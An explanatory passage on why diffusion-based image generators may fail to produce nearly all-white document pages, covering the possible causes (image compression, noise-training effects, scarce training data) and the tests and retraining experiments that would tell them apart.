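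Compression is an unlikely cause in some newer models. When Lin and colleagues compressed and then expanded pages of text with the compressors of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev, fewer than 0.2% of the characters changed, as read by another model. Lin and colleagues didn't test the four older generators. For current models, *InsightTok* (2026) includes a test with prompts for paragraphs on blank backgrounds. The test scores only the text, but a tester could also measure the brightness of the same pictures.

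The tester should first generate more pictures from the same caption. If 300 pictures include no white page, the rule of three puts the rate for that caption below about 1%. The tester should then ask for other large plain areas, such as a white wall or a completely black night sky. If the model can draw the wall but not the paper, the problem is specific to documents. If it fails on all of them, it may have trouble with very bright or very dark areas.

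The way a diffusion model learns from noise may make it less likely to generate pages that are almost entirely white. It is trained on real pictures with different amounts of noise added. If even the noisiest ones keep a faint trace of the original, the model can learn to infer the overall brightness from that trace. A new picture starts from pure noise, which has no such trace and averages out to a medium brightness, so the finished picture may also tend toward medium brightness.

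A search of the training set should count white documents in both the pictures and the captions. If many thousands appear with good captions, rarity is an unlikely explanation for the absence.

All four models are diffusion models that work on compressed images, so their failure doesn't show whether that shared design is the cause. A model trained on the same data without compression, or without diffusion, would be a more useful comparison than a fifth model of the same kind.

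**Retraining.** The last test needs four versions of one generator: the original, one with more white documents in its training data, one whose training includes pure noise, and one with both changes. If the extra documents alone restore the white areas, more data can fix the problem. If only the noise change restores them, the design is the likely cause and more documents would not help. In the text-encoder experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, training each generator took 32 GPUs about a week, so four versions of that size would take about a month on the same hardware. Training an existing model further would take less compute, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the extra training might have been too short.
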